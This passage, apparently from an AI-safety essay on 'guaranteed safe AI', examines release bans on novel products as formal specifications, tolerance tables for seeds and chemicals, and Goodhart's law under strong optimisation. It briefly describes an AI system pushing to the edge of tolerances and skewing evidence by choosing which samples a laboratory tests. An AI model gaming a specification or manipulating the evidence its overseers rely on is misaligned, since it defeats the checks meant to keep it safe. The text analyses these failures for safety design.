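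The drafters might count only intended products. This would allow the boiler, but it would also have excused the PFOA in Inhance's containers. They could instead ask what would have happened without the system, since the logs might have burned or rotted anyway. Answering that counterfactual question requires a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that formal definitions of causation exist, but that the concept is not easy to formalise in general.

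| Tolerance | What it makes possible | What else it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 changed letters | Sowing ordinary seed | Up to 20 designed changes |
| The same, but only if the system made no changes | Sowing ordinary seed | Natural mutants that the system has searched for |
| Wood smoke listed as one item | Heating with wood | Smoke from treated wood, if the records are false |
| Unidentified compounds below 0.1 per cent | Most combustion and manufacturing | Small amounts of very toxic compounds |
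| Anything the system did not intend | Almost all industry | Harmful by-products |

The tolerance for seed that the system has not altered, combined with a rule on selection, seems the easiest to defend, because equipment records can support much of it. The exception for unintended output is the hardest to defend, because it would remove a release ban's advantage over the laws that did not cover PFOA and GenX as by-products.

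### Whether such a system could do anything useful

These tests support a general objection to conservative specifications. In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic doubted that anyone could find a specification that was both achievable and sufficient for safety. He expected a system under cautious constraints either to do nothing or to keep the world on whatever path seemed least harmful. He also argued that a specification that let a system help in ways its designers had not considered would also let it do harm in such ways.

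Dalrymple accepted that the system might do nothing, but replied that people can still specify some very valuable tasks. His example was a fleet of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and speak to people only through a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI. He also wanted the specification to keep the risk of catastrophe below a reasonable threshold, such as one event per thousand years, rather than minimise every effect.

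The reply works well for tasks with familiar outputs. The baseline can include solar panels, bolts and cables, and the robots would need only small tolerances for things like worn lubricant and smoke from a hot drill. The reply works much less well for tasks meant to produce something new. A system that designs medicines or materials is valuable because its products do not yet exist, so no tolerance for accidental variation will help it. Human reviewers would have to approve each product, and most of the safety would then depend on those reviewers.

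A numerical risk threshold does not solve the problem either. To show that 20 tolerated changes keep the risk below one catastrophe in a thousand years, someone would have to estimate what the most dangerous 20 changes could do, and the release ban is meant to make that estimate unnecessary.

### Why stronger optimisation breaks a proxy

The ban aims to control unknown danger, and it uses newness as a proxy. It is therefore subject to Goodhart's law, under which a proxy fails once a capable system makes it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when it applies to a system with strong planning abilities.

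The larger number of attempts is only part of the reason, because stronger optimisation also changes which permitted designs get used. For example, manufacturers want coatings that last, and molecules that resist wear often resist breakdown in the environment too. More useful coatings therefore tend to be more harmful, even among those that satisfy the rule.

Suppose that usefulness and harm are normally distributed among the permitted designs, with a correlation of 0.5, and that harm is serious when it is more than three standard deviations above average. A permitted design picked at random has about a 0.13 per cent chance of being seriously harmful. If a firm tries ten designs and sells the most useful, the chance is roughly 0.7 per cent. If an AI system compares a million and picks the most useful, it is about 25 per cent. The rule and the set of permitted designs are the same in each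 case. The distribution is invented, and comparing more designs would lower the risk if useful designs tended to be safer. Even so, firms' record of safe products is weak evidence that a design chosen through a thorough search would be safe.

A closed list of chemicals still leaves many combinations for such a search. The 42,578 active substances on the TSCA Inventory can form about 906 million pairs, not counting different proportions of the same pair. A ban that copied TSCA's rule on blends would permit nearly every pair that does not react.

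A ban reduces the pressure because a system can satisfy it completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues want for a specification, whereas a system can always raise a score. It gains nothing by making its products more familiar than the ban requires. But a system with other goals, such as profit or crop yield, can still benefit from going as far as the tolerances allow. It can also gain by influencing the evidence in K, for example by choosing which samples the laboratory tests. A firm could do this too, but it would risk prosecution, and the threat of punishment may not deter an AI system.

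Drafters could look for weak points before the ban takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, and the solver used by Vernie and Grabmair does this for statutes. Several teams could separately write the ban as a program, and the solver would find releases that one version permits and another forbids. People could then decide those cases. The method cannot find an error that every version shares, such as an omission of by-products.
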